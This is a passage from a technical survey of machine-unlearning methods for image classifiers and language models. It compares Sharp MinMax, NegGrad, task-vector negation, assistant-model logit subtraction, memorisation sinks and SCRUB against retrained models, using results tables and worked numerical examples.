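The best result, in the last row, clearly improves on NegGrad with SAM. Sharp MinMax left 7.1% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 19.0% for NegGrad with SAM, but its accuracy was 1.2 points lower on both the retain and test sets. Its score has factors of 0.974 for retain, 0.962 for forget and 0.966 for test, and the unrounded factors multiply to 0.906. The forget factor for NegGrad with SAM is only about 0.84, which accounts for the whole gap between the two scores.

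Sharp MinMax with SAM also beats NegGrad with SGD on all three accuracies, which could not happen if the two methods were just at different points on the same trade-off between forgetting and preserving. General damage to the model might explain why SGD seemed to forget better than SAM under NegGrad, but it cannot explain this result. It is unclear how far NegGrad with SAM could have closed the gap with a smaller alpha. Its accuracy on the retain set was 98.6%, so it could have lost some of that accuracy in exchange for more forgetting.

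The size of the gain depends heavily on the optimiser. All three versions with SAM or ASAM brought forget accuracy down to 6 or 7%, but with ASAM, accuracy on the retain and test sets fell much more, and the advantage over NegGrad shrank to about a point. The accuracy loss was more severe on ImageNet, where Sharp MinMax with ASAM at radius 0.1 cut accuracy on the highly memorised images to 10.6% but also reduced test accuracy to 66.3%, from 75.0% for the original model.

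The ImageNet results are better at radius 1.0. Sharp MinMax had 15.9% accuracy on the highly memorised images, compared with 28.4% for NegGrad with the same optimiser. Its retain accuracy was 88.0%, compared with NegGrad's 90.8%, and its test accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 73.5%. Averaged over the three forget sets, Sharp MinMax scored 87.9 and NegGrad scored 84.8, with almost no variation between seeds.

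Tang and Khanna also compared the methods on four original CIFAR-100 models trained with different versions of SGD and SAM. With SAM as the unlearning optimiser, Sharp MinMax beat NegGrad on all four, by about 8 to 10 points on average. The margin was smaller when they blurred the images with an effect like frosted glass. Sharp MinMax then scored 81.4 and NegGrad 79.3, both using ASAM.

### Where the improvement comes from

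Sharp MinMax makes three changes to NegGrad with SGD. It splits the weights into a retain part and a forget part, uses SAM on the retain part, and uses sharpness maximization on the forget part, though the forget step may not actually maximize sharpness. The claim about overfitting concerns only the third change.

Splitting the weights without changing the optimiser lowers the average score. With SGD in both parts, the score is 76.8 on CIFAR-100, against 81.8 for NegGrad, and 80.2 on ImageNet, against 83.8. The lower CIFAR-100 score comes from the highly memorised images, where accuracy is 20.8% instead of 12.9%. Retain and test accuracy are within a point of NegGrad's. Apparently, gradient ascent on 30% of the weights is weaker than ascent on all of them. This result is evidence against the idea that the method works by keeping the two sets from interfering with each other.

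Tang and Khanna's experiments don't isolate the effect of sharpness maximization, because whenever they switch from SGD to SAM or ASAM, they change the training method for both the retain part and the forget part. They don't report the two runs needed to isolate it, one with SAM on the retain part and plain gradient ascent on the forget part, and one with SGD on the retain part and sharpness maximization on the forget part.

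There is indirect evidence that most of the split model's drop in forget accuracy comes from the new forget step. Under NegGrad, ASAM with radius 0.1 behaves almost exactly like SGD, and each of the three accuracies on the highly memorised images differs by no more than a point between them. Replacing SGD with this version of ASAM should therefore make little difference to the retain part of the split model. Yet the change cut the split model's forget accuracy from 20.8% to 6.1%, presumably mostly because of the forget step. SAM's large advantage over ASAM seems to come from the retain side, because forget accuracy is about the same for both while retain accuracy differs by five to eight points.

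Even so, a stronger effect from the forget step may come from larger updates rather than from sharpness. In the artificial two-class network, an image with margin z changes the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^z). Suppose a forget image has a margin of 0, and the shift in the weights raises it to 1. The relative size of the update is then 0.50 for plain ascent, 0.27 for ordinary SAM, and 2 × 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.73 for sharpness maximization. Sharpness maximization therefore takes bigger steps than plain ascent, whatever their direction, and plain ascent with a higher learning rate on the forget part might give the same result. The calculation also suggests that the forget step is sharpness maximization, since ordinary SAM should have weakened the ascent. But this is weak evidence, because the calculation ignores how the shift changes the rest of a deep network, and the measurements of the loss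 surface are evidence against that interpretation.

On CIFAR-100, Tang and Khanna found that a forget part containing 10% of the weights worked about as well as one containing 30%, and that 50% worked slightly better. The average score rose from 87.9 to 89.6 for the model originally trained with SGD, and from 85.6 to 89.7 for the one trained with ASAM. They attribute the method's success to confining overfitting to "only a small portion" of the weights, but if that were the main reason, one would expect the size of the forget part to matter more. A useful control would be to choose the forget part's weights at random. If that worked as well, ranking the weights by gradient would be unnecessary, and the confusion over which end of the ranking to use would hardly matter.

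### Results that favour other methods

Different methods work best on the three forget sets, according to ToW scores on CIFAR-100. SalUn, which inspired the split, uses random relabelling to update only a selected part of the weights. SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, also pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set.

| Method and optimiser | Highly memorised | Middle | Weakly memorised | Average |
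|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad, SGD | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| NegGrad, SAM 0.1 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 94.2 | 83.5 |
| SalUn, ASAM 1.0 | 73.3 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 84.6 |
| SCRUB, ASAM 1.0 | 50.3 | 73.4 | 97.6 | 73.8 |
| Sharp MinMax, SGD | 70.8 | 76.7 | 82.9 | 76.8 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM 1.0 | 82.3 | 94.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Sharp MinMax, SAM 0.1 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 91.3 |

On the weakly memorised images, SCRUB and NegGrad both beat Sharp MinMax. On ImageNet, SalUn with ASAM scored 95.6 on these images, and the best version of Sharp MinMax scored 90.0. An untouched model would score about 100, so the highest score here goes to the method that does the least damage. An owner who checked and found that the images were only weakly memorised could skip the procedure. The averages therefore combine how well a method removes images with how little damage it does when there is little to remove, and they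 understate Sharp MinMax's lead on the images that do need removing.

Sharp MinMax is also not the best method on CIFAR-10, where Tang and Khanna used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and a randomly chosen forget set. SalUn scored 98.1 there with plain SGD, while Sharp MinMax scored 93.3 with SGD and roughly 96 to 97 with ASAM. Tang and Khanna suggest that deliberate overfitting may be too aggressive for small-scale unlearning. Another explanation is that the random forget set had hardly any memorised detail to remove, since the retrained model got 92.6% of the forget images right and 92.5% of the test images.

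Results were similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 100,000-image version of ImageNet, with another random forget set. SCRUB with ASAM scored 94.9 and kept 98.0% accuracy on the retain set, while Sharp MinMax with ASAM scored 93.4 but kept only 87.7%. The scores are close because Sharp MinMax's forget accuracy of 43.2%, far below the retrained model's 59.4%, raised its score.

Sharp MinMax is slower than most other methods. With ASAM, its running time on CIFAR-100 was about twice that of NegGrad with SGD, and nearly all of the extra time went to computing ASAM's second gradient. A faster version of SAM takes its uphill direction from the optimiser's record of earlier steps. With this version, NegGrad averaged 86.2, close to the 87.9 of Sharp MinMax with ASAM, in a little over half the time. Sharp MinMax's average fell to 80.1 with the faster version.

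Sharp MinMax failed most severely on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Tang and Khanna trained it on CIFAR-100 with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Without ASAM, Sharp MinMax scored 14.8 on the highly memorised images, 42.1 on the middle group and 95.2 on the weakly memorised ones, for an average of 50.7, compared with 82.6 for NegGrad.

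These figures suggest that the method failed to forget rather than that it damaged the model. A damaged model would have lost accuracy on the retain and test sets and scored badly on the weakly memorised images too. An almost unchanged model would score close to the retrained model's accuracy on each forget set, which matches these figures. The ResNet-50 results also suggest a failure to forget, since the split without SAM again forgot less than NegGrad did.

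Adding ASAM raised Sharp MinMax's average on the transformer to 91.8, ahead of NegGrad's 83.1 with the same optimiser. But its score of 103.4 on the weakly memorised images raises that average considerably. On the highly memorised images, the hardest case and the one for which Tang and Khanna most recommend the method, Sharp MinMax scored 76.3, below NegGrad's 82.9. Tang and Khanna call these results preliminary and note that AdamW is more sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning might change the ranking.

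## Overfitting a separate copy or a removable part, then taking it away

Sharp MinMax overfits a part of the model that stays in use. Other methods overfit something that can be removed, usually a copy of the model, a small helper model or a reserved group of neurons. They train it on the forget set in the ordinary way, by lowering the loss, and then subtract or delete it.

### Subtracting an overfitted copy

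In the simplest version, as in the heron example, the owner trains a copy on the forget set and subtracts the change in its weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this change a *task vector* and scale it before subtracting:

new weights = original − λ × (overfitted copy − original)

The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the move. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes an unlearning version in which the copy is trained "until the model overfits" and λ is 1.

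Suppose a model has two weights, a shared one that matters for many images and a private one that matters only for the forget set. In the original model they are 1.0 and 0.8. Training the copy moves them to 1.1 and 1.4, so the task vector is (0.1, 0.6), and subtracting it with λ = 1 gives new weights of (0.9, 0.2). The private weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2, as intended. But the shared weight also falls, from 1.0 to 0.9, which changes the model's answers on other images. This happens because the copy was trained only on the forget set, so its training did nothing to keep the shared weight at 1.0.

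Choosing a smaller λ does not solve this. With λ = 0.5, the result is (0.95, 0.5), which halves both the collateral change and the removal. The procedure also doesn't determine the right λ. If a retrained model's private weight would be 0, the right λ for that weight is 4/3, but the owner can't know this without retraining. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing on held-out data.

They tried negation on CLIP, an image model that can classify pictures by a new list of labels without further training. The targets were eight tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and the control task was ImageNet. These are the accuracies in percent for the largest model:

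| Edit | Target tasks (average) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Gradient ascent caused more forgetting but ruined the model. Negation lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, the same as moving the weights equally far in a random direction, so the overlap between these tasks and ImageNet seems to have done little extra harm. Negation also worked on the language model GPT-2 Large. After Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a copy trained on toxic comments, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, whereas gradient ascent raised it above ten billion.

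These results are about removing skills, though. Each copy learned to do a task well on new pictures, and negation made the model worse at that task in general. Removing the influence of 3,000 particular photographs from a classifier requires a narrower change.

The copy also has little left to learn if the model has already memorised the forget set. In the CLIP experiment, training raised the copy's average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 94.0%, so there was plenty of change to measure. A classifier that already labels its forget images correctly and confidently has a loss near zero on them, so further training hardly changes its weights. The owner could multiply the small difference in weights by a large λ, but this would also magnify any accidental changes from the copy's training.

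### How negation compares with retraining

Negation has done less well in recent tests that include a retrained model. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) removed groups of related classes, such as five kinds of tree, from ResNet-50 classifiers that started from pretrained weights. On CIFAR-100, negation cut accuracy on the removed classes to 2.3%, but test accuracy was 72.8%, against 80.5% for the retrained model. Its ToW score (computed here with absolute differences) was 85.8, below NegGrad's 89.9. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap in test accuracy was about 12 points.

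Tang and colleagues blame the overlap between the negated vector and directions in the weights that the model needs for the retain set. Their method also subtracts a correction, but computes it from the existing weights instead of training a copy. In each layer, they find the main directions in which the network's internal signals vary for forget images and for retain images. They then multiply the correction along each forget direction by roughly 1/(1 + c·s²), where s measures that direction's overlap with the retain directions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and c is a penalty.

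In the two-weight example, a penalty of 4 would leave the private weight's change at 0.6 and shrink the shared weight's change from 0.1 to 0.02, giving (0.98, 0.2). The best version of this method scored 98.5 on CIFAR-100. In ablations, the overlap penalty accounted for essentially all of the gain over plain projection, which supports the paper's explanation of why negation does worse.

In the same experiments, no method Tang and colleagues tested reproduced retraining when the forget set was a random sample of images instead of whole classes. NegGrad and their own method changed the model very little. The relabelling methods made the forget images easier to identify, with a membership inference attack right 84 to 88% of the time, compared with 63 to 68% under retraining. Tang and colleagues conclude that their method is suitable only for removing concepts, not individual examples.

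*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a task vector captures individual examples. The paper uses negation to undo training on wrong labels, and it found that vectors made from different random draws of wrong labels cluster around one shared direction. That direction is useful for undoing the effect of label noise in general, but it can't contain much information about which image had which label, because it stays the same whichever labels are wrong.

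Even when negation targets a whole skill, the damage to other skills varies a lot. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) applied negation to models that control robots. The target skill disappeared, but only two of five pairs of skills had a strength of negation that removed one skill selectively.

### Subtracting predictions instead of weights

An overfitted copy's predictions can also be useful. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter books from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. They trained a copy further on the books and discussions of them, and called it the *reinforced model*.

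A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a *logit*, and turns these scores into probabilities. If the reinforced model's logit for a token is higher than the original's, the extra training on the books made that token more likely. Eldan and Russinovich therefore lower it:

generic logit = original logit − a × max(0, reinforced logit − original logit)

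They set a to 5. Suppose the text is "Harry went back to class where he saw", and the original model's logits are 8 for "Ron" and 6 for "his". If the reinforced model's logits are 9 and 6, the generic logits are 8 − 5 × (9 − 8) = 3 for "Ron" and 6 for "his", so "his" becomes the generic prediction. They then train the original model to predict such generic tokens on the text of the books. They use the reinforced model only to produce labels for this training.

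They combined these labels with generic predictions from another source. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced a dictionary listing replacements for about 1,500 names and expressions, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and the original model predicted how the altered text would continue. After 120 training steps, a score for familiarity with the books had fallen from 0.290 to 0.007, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, had fallen from 57.7% to 55.7%.

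Without the dictionary, the reinforced model achieved little and was completely ineffective on basic prompts, such as one asking for the names of Harry Potter's best friends. One reason is that where the original model was already nearly certain of a name, reinforcement made almost no difference. Another is that reinforcement sometimes changed which of two names from the books ranked higher. If it moved probability from "Ron" to "Hermione", the formula lowered "Hermione" and left "Ron" as the most likely answer. The dictionary alone could reach the same familiarity score, but HellaSwag accuracy then fell to 54%, so the overfitted copy improved the trade-off between forgetting and general performance.

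Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, subtract logits every time the model runs, and never change its weights. They train a small *assistant* model to remember the forget documents and to be completely undecided about everything else, with equal probability on every token. The output is

final logit = original logit − a × assistant logit

For the prompt "Isaac Newton was a famous", suppose the original model gives logits of 6 for "physicist", 2 for "painter" and 1 for "farmer". An assistant that has memorised a biography of Newton might give 5, 0 and 0. Subtracting these with a = 1 leaves 1, 2 and 1, so "physicist" is no longer the most likely token. For a prompt about Aristotle, the assistant gives every token the same logit, and subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the original model's probabilities unchanged.

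This reversal makes training easier. A model trained with gradient ascent has to preserve all its knowledge outside the forget set, and a few retain documents represent that knowledge poorly. The assistant model only has to lack that knowledge, so it can be small. Ji and colleagues used the first 8 of Llama 2's 32 layers and trained fewer than 20 million added parameters.

Ji and colleagues tested the assistant method on TOFU, a benchmark with questions about 200 invented authors. Its forget quality score, which goes up to 1, measures how closely the model resembles one trained without the forget authors. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, the assistant method scored 0.48. The best rival scored 0.29 and lowered the model's general utility from 0.62 to 0.53, while the assistant method kept it at 0.62. However, the assistant method reduced the overlap between the model's answers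 and the reference answers for the retained authors from 98.2 to 85.9. For every method, Ji and colleagues reported results from the training epoch with the highest forget quality, which an owner could not identify without a retrained model for comparison.

The full method trained the assistant on paraphrases of the forget documents and taught it to be undecided about altered, incorrect versions of the facts. In the ablation, forget quality fell from 0.52 to about 10⁻⁹ without the paraphrases, although the overlap with the reference answers hardly changed. Without the incorrect versions, utility fell from 0.62 to 0.55. Overfitting the assistant to the exact documents was evidently not enough. It had to learn the facts well enough to recognise them when reworded, without learning anything more.

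The method is also poorly suited to deletion requests. The original model's weights are unchanged, so they still contain the material, and the owner has to run a second model trained to know it. This may stop users from getting the information, but anyone who obtains the weights of both models could get it from either one.

### Building a removable part into the model

If memorised details collected in known neurons during the original training, the owner could later switch those neurons off. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think this might work. In a small image classifier, the researchers removed neurons one at a time until the model changed its answer for a given image, which took about 5 neurons for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one.

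*Example-tied dropout* modifies dropout, a standard training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. A fixed share of the neurons in each layer is always on. Each training example also has its own small set of memorisation neurons, which are on only when that example is in the batch. After training, the memorisation neurons are switched off permanently.

The table shows percentage accuracies before and after this step, for classifiers trained on data with 10% wrong labels. For the mislabelled images, accuracy means agreement with the *wrong* label. MNIST and SVHN are collections of images of handwritten digits and house numbers, respectively.

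| Dataset | Mislabelled: before | Mislabelled: after | Correctly labelled: before | Correctly labelled: after | Test: before | Test: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 3.1 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 | 1.4 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 |

Deleting the neurons removes almost all the wrong labels, but it also removes the right answer for about 9% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Maini and colleagues found that most of these images were unusual or ambiguous, as one would expect if the deleted neurons held all kinds of memorised details, including useful ones. Test accuracy rose here because the network also lost its wrong labels. It might well fall if the training labels had been clean, because Feldman and Zhang found that memorised examples are useful for training.

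This design is harder to apply to language models, because they learn grammar and facts from the same sentences that they memorise. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried letting repeated texts update only a set of memorisation neurons, and all other texts update only the remaining, general neurons. This resembles Sharp MinMax's split of the weights. The general neurons learned less, because the repeated texts never updated them. Deleting the memorisation neurons also damaged the model, and did more damage the longer training had run. Every text had passed through all the neurons, so the general ones had adapted to the presence of the memorisation neurons.

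The *memorization sinks* design fixes both problems. Every text updates a shared 70 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers. The rest are sinks, and each text switches on its own fixed set of about a third of them. Between two appearances of a repeated text, thousands of other texts overwrite what the shared neurons memorised from it. They overwrite its sinks much less often, so the memorised details build up there. The shared neurons also can't come to rely on any particular sink, because each one is usually off.

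Ghosal and colleagues trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with repeated children's stories. With the sinks removed, the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models. Removal also closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, but almost half of the memorisation may remain in the shared neurons. The design also depends on recognising repeats, so that the same text always gets the same sinks. It tolerated errors in 10% of these assignments but worked noticeably worse when half were wrong.

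The original sinks could not remove one chosen source. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model in which each of about six million Wikipedia articles had a random set of 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000. To "forget" an article, they ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. This mostly removed facts that appeared only in the forgotten article and that a model retrained without it could not guess. Facts shared with other articles survived, as they did in the retrained model. Gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. On four general benchmarks, the model with sinks averaged 56.0%, against 55.5% for an ordinary model.

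Of these methods, this one comes closest to matching retraining, but in these tests the deleted article was still in the weights, and the model just didn't use that article's sinks. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting an article's sinks to zero to make the removal permanent. That would not scale well with these settings. Each article uses 1/80 of the pool, so each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and about 55 permanent deletions would zero half the pool for all articles. A larger pool would help but would make the model larger. The owner also has to decide before training what counts as a source, a drawback shared with SISA.

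### A bounded loss and an assumption about separation

All these methods avoid the unbounded objective of gradient ascent. The loss of an overfitting copy can't fall below zero, and training slows as the probability the copy assigns to the right answers approaches 1. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges, and infers that it is less likely than gradient ascent to remove too much.

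However, the choice of λ brings back some of the same problem, since nothing limits how far the owner extrapolates. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this with task vectors carried over from one image model to another. At λ = 0.5, negation lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. At λ = 1, the losses were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 1 therefore removed about half as much target accuracy as the first 0.5 had, and did around three times the damage to the control tasks. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on the target and the controls fell together, and near complete erasure, the last eight points of forgetting came with a 25-point loss on a control task. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation* points out that damage also accumulates when an owner handles one removal request after another.

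Subtraction avoids harming the model's other abilities only if what the copy learns from the forget set is separate from what the model needs elsewhere. In the two-weight example, the task vector would have to be (0, 0.6). *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that negation works in a simplified transformer when the other tasks are unrelated to the target or contradict it. Neither condition holds when the forget set and the remaining data both contain photographs of herons.

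The evidence on ordinary language models is mixed. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that intervening on a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers, eliminated memorisation in the Pythia models. This suggests memorisation can be quite concentrated even without sinks, but a small set of parameters may still have other functions. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), deleting neurons or weights after training also suppressed memorisation, but it substantially reduced accuracy, particularly on mathematical tasks.

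How well this works may depend largely on how unusual the memorised material is. Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 20,000 children's stories and made them memorise either 100 ordinary stories or 100 stories with random strings attached, each repeated 128 times. They then looked for the responsible neurons and deleted them. With the better of two search methods, the random strings could be removed with little damage, while the ordinary stories were hard to remove. The researchers also proved, for a simple linear network, that gradient descent does not learn to store a memorised example separately when it can reuse general features instead. Subtracting an overfitted copy is therefore more likely to work for mislabelled pictures and random strings than for typical photographs or ordinary prose.

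## The argument that forgetting should imitate a model that never saw the data

NegGrad and Sharp MinMax train a model to get the forget set wrong, but a model retrained without those examples often labels them correctly. If unlearning is meant to make the model indistinguishable from a retrained one, these methods have the wrong target, however well they limit the damage to performance on other data.

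### How often the retrained model is right

The two targets differ most when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove a simple bound for this case. If |F| is the number of forget examples, the retrained model's accuracies on the test set and the forget set satisfy

Pr[the two accuracies differ by ε or more] ≤ 2 · exp(−2 · |F| · ε²)

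The retrained model has trained on neither the forget set nor the test set, so a random forget set is in effect a second test set. With 3,000 forget images, the chance that the model's accuracy on the two sets differs by three percentage points or more is below 1%. Consistent with this, the retrained model in Tang and Khanna's CIFAR-10 experiment was about 93% accurate on both. A method that drove forget accuracy to zero there would miss the retrained model's accuracy by about 93 percentage points.

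The bound doesn't apply to forget sets chosen for some property. On the highly memorised CIFAR-100 images, the retrained model is right only about 3% of the time, so a model trained to be wrong ends up close to the target, at least in accuracy. In the middle group, more than half of the images should keep their correct labels, but the ascent objective doesn't identify which ones. The objection is therefore strong for random or typical images and much weaker for the unusual ones that best suit Sharp MinMax. Tang and Khanna, citing Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, acknowledge as a limitation that NegGrad's objective encourages misclassification and so does not match the retrained target.

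### How abnormal errors reveal what was removed

A model over-forgets when it does worse on the forget set than the retrained model. This can defeat the purpose of a privacy request, because an outsider may notice the unusual errors. Golatkar and colleagues call this the *Streisand effect*, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the picture famous.

They showed this with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the classes. With ten classes, entropy ranges from zero, when one class gets all the probability, to about 2.3, when every class gets the same. The original model was very confident on the forget images, and the retrained model was less so. After training with random labels, the entropies clustered near the maximum, unlike those of the retrained model. Someone trying to identify the removed images could therefore look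 for near-maximum entropy, and might learn more from the unlearned model than from the original.

Kurmanji and colleagues ran an actual attack on their own method, SCRUB. It starts with two copies of the original model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" that learns to follow the teacher on the retain set and to move away from it on the forget set. If d(x) is the KL divergence between their output probabilities for image x (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), the student minimises

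a × (average d on the retain set) + g × (average ordinary loss on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set)

where a and g are adjustable weights. Training on all three terms together made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and finishes with extra retain passes to repair any damage.

The attack tried to tell forget images from test images by their losses, so an accuracy of 50% would mean perfect protection. When the forget set was 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class, the attack was right 65.3% of the time on the original ResNet-18 model and 54.0% on the retrained one. After SCRUB it was right 78.0% of the time, so SCRUB left these images less protected than they were in the original model.

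Kurmanji and colleagues fix this with a *rewind* step:

1. Set aside held-out images from the same distribution as the forget set, for example from the same class.
2. Run SCRUB to the end and save the model after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the held-out images.
4. Go back to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The held-out images were never in the training data, so the model can only get them right by generalising. Its error on them therefore serves as an estimate of the retrained model's error on the forget set. Rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy from 78.0% to 58.7%. The procedure did not need to rewind in the other three CIFAR-10 tests reported with it.

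Rewinding corrects over-forgetting well if the held-out images resemble the forget images, but they probably won't when the forget images are highly memorised. Ordinary test images from the same classes are far easier than outliers that a retrained model gets right 3% of the time, so the rewind would stop much too early. Rewinding also matches only the average error, and two models can have the same average while being wrong on different images.

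Restricting which weights can change is not enough to prevent over-forgetting. *FaLW* (2026) examined SalUn, the relabelling method whose weight mask inspired Sharp MinMax's split. Across several settings, SalUn consistently gave the forget data lower predicted probabilities than the retrained model did, even though SalUn also trained on the retain set.

### Why ascent goes wrong when the two sets are related

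Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also argue that ascent can harm the retain set because the two sets are statistically dependent. Their simplest case has fourteen training examples at four points on a line: five negative ones at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. The classifier has only two weights and can't classify all four points correctly. At best, it classifies 13 examples correctly and misclassifies the one at 3.

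Now the owner wants to remove two of the four examples at 4. Retraining would still misclassify the example at 3 and get the other 11 retain examples right. With descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set, the two forget examples cancel the two retain examples at 4, as if that point were empty. The classifier then does best by getting the example at 3 right and misclassifying the point at 4, so it gets 10 retain examples right and 2 wrong. Further training on the retain set may not fix this, because the new solution is a local minimum.

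The cancellation depends on how heavily the loss weights each set. The example weights every data point equally, which corresponds to an alpha of 12/14, or about 0.86, in NegGrad. This is the threshold Tang and Khanna derive. By the same counting, the failure disappears once alpha exceeds roughly 0.92. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues correctly reply that one can construct a similar counterexample for any weighting, but a higher alpha requires more forget examples at the shared point.

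A more serious limitation is that a classifier with two weights is too small to overfit. No classifier can treat identical forget and retain examples differently, but a large network might change its answer for a forget example without changing its answer for a similar retain example. The argument for deliberate overfitting depends on this ability.

Their main theorem concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights. In the simplest case each example has one feature, and each feature has its own weight. Suppose there are 100 examples, 10 of them to forget. A certain feature occurs in 21 examples, only one of which is in the forget set. Removing the forget set raises the feature's share of the data from 21% to 22.2% (20 of 90), so retraining should slightly *increase* its weight. Ascent on the one forget example reduces it instead. With a penalty strength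 of 0.01, the formulas in the theorem give:

| Solution | Weight |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.24 |
| Retrained model | 2.28 |
| Descent and ascent, averages weighted equally | 1.87 |

Here the retrained solution and the descent–ascent solution lie on opposite sides of the original. Every step towards the descent–ascent solution moves the model further from the retrained one, so even stopping early is worse than leaving the model unchanged. If the feature is instead sufficiently overrepresented in the forget set, the objective has no minimum and the weight decreases without bound.

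However, weighting the two averages equally amounts to an alpha of 0.5, far below what Tang and Khanna use. With an alpha of 0.99 and the penalty scaled in proportion, the same calculation gives 2.27, almost the retrained value. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against strong ascent than against ascent in general. But at 0.99 nearly all the improvement comes from continued training on the retain set, which would reach the retrained solution by itself in a problem with a single best answer. In deep networks, by contrast, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that once a network has fitted its forget examples, further training on the retain set barely changes its predictions for them. Developers turn to ascent for this reason.

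*Ascent Fails to Forget* tests gradient ascent on ResNet-9, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images. Three sets are random, and the other six contain the images with the strongest effects on the model's predictions along one of two shared patterns. The researchers ran ascent alone and ascent followed in each epoch by descent on the retain set, with many combinations of learning rate and duration. For each combination, they used KLoM to compare 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones.

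Most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it. No setting showed any sign of unlearning on the hardest images. Some gradient ascent runs brought random forget sets closer to the target but significantly degraded the model. On one of the patterned sets, some gradient descent runs succeeded in removing 0.2% of the data with about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

When the forget set was only ten random images, a few runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to work well. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this success an illusion, because an owner would have to know the learning rate and stopping point in advance, and they could identify the good runs only by comparing them with retrained models. This is a fair criticism of much of the field, since anyone who tries enough settings on a small forget set will eventually find one that looks successful.

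These results are strong evidence against simple ascent, but they do not test Sharp MinMax. They also do not establish that dependence is the cause, because the hardest forget sets contain images that are both related to the retain set and unusually influential, and either property could make them hard to remove. The researchers leave open which correlations do the most harm.

Ascent can also work in theory. For linear classifiers, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves that a single ascent step gives weights pointing in nearly the same direction as the retrained model's, provided the owner chooses the right step size. The paper also describes a setting in which the model still generalises well afterwards.

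### A separate target for every example

Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem. The loss on each forget example should rise to the level the retrained model would have and then stop, but the owner does not know that level, and it differs between examples. When they followed individual images through a run of SCRUB, the images reached their targets at different times, and many then overshot. No single stopping point suited every image, which is also a problem for the rewind step.

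The assumption that forgetting should raise the loss on forget images but not on retain images is unreliable. If a forget image is similar to a retain image, a model retrained without it can do worse on the retain image too. The loss on a forget image may also hardly rise if enough similar images remain in the training data.

If the owner had the retrained model's outputs but not its weights, *oracle matching* would train the original model to reproduce those outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, by minimising the squared difference. Training has a natural end point because the gradient vanishes when the outputs match. In the experiments, oracle matching closely reproduced the retrained models' behaviour using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Outputs on individual examples rarely overshot those of the retrained models, and a retain sample equal to about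 4% of the dataset was enough.

*Datamodel matching* replaces the unavailable outputs with predictions. A datamodel is a formula that predicts how a model's output on one input depends on which examples are in its training data. Georgiev and colleagues train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula to the results. It gives every training example i a weight β_i(x), its estimated effect on the output for input x. The predicted output without the forget set is

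target for x = original output for x − sum of β_i(x) over the forget set

Take as the output the margin by which the model favours the right label, and suppose that the forget set contains two heron photographs, the unusual one from above and an ordinary one. The following numbers are invented:

| Photograph | Original margin | Effect of the photograph itself | Effect of the other photograph | Target margin |
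|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Ordinary | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

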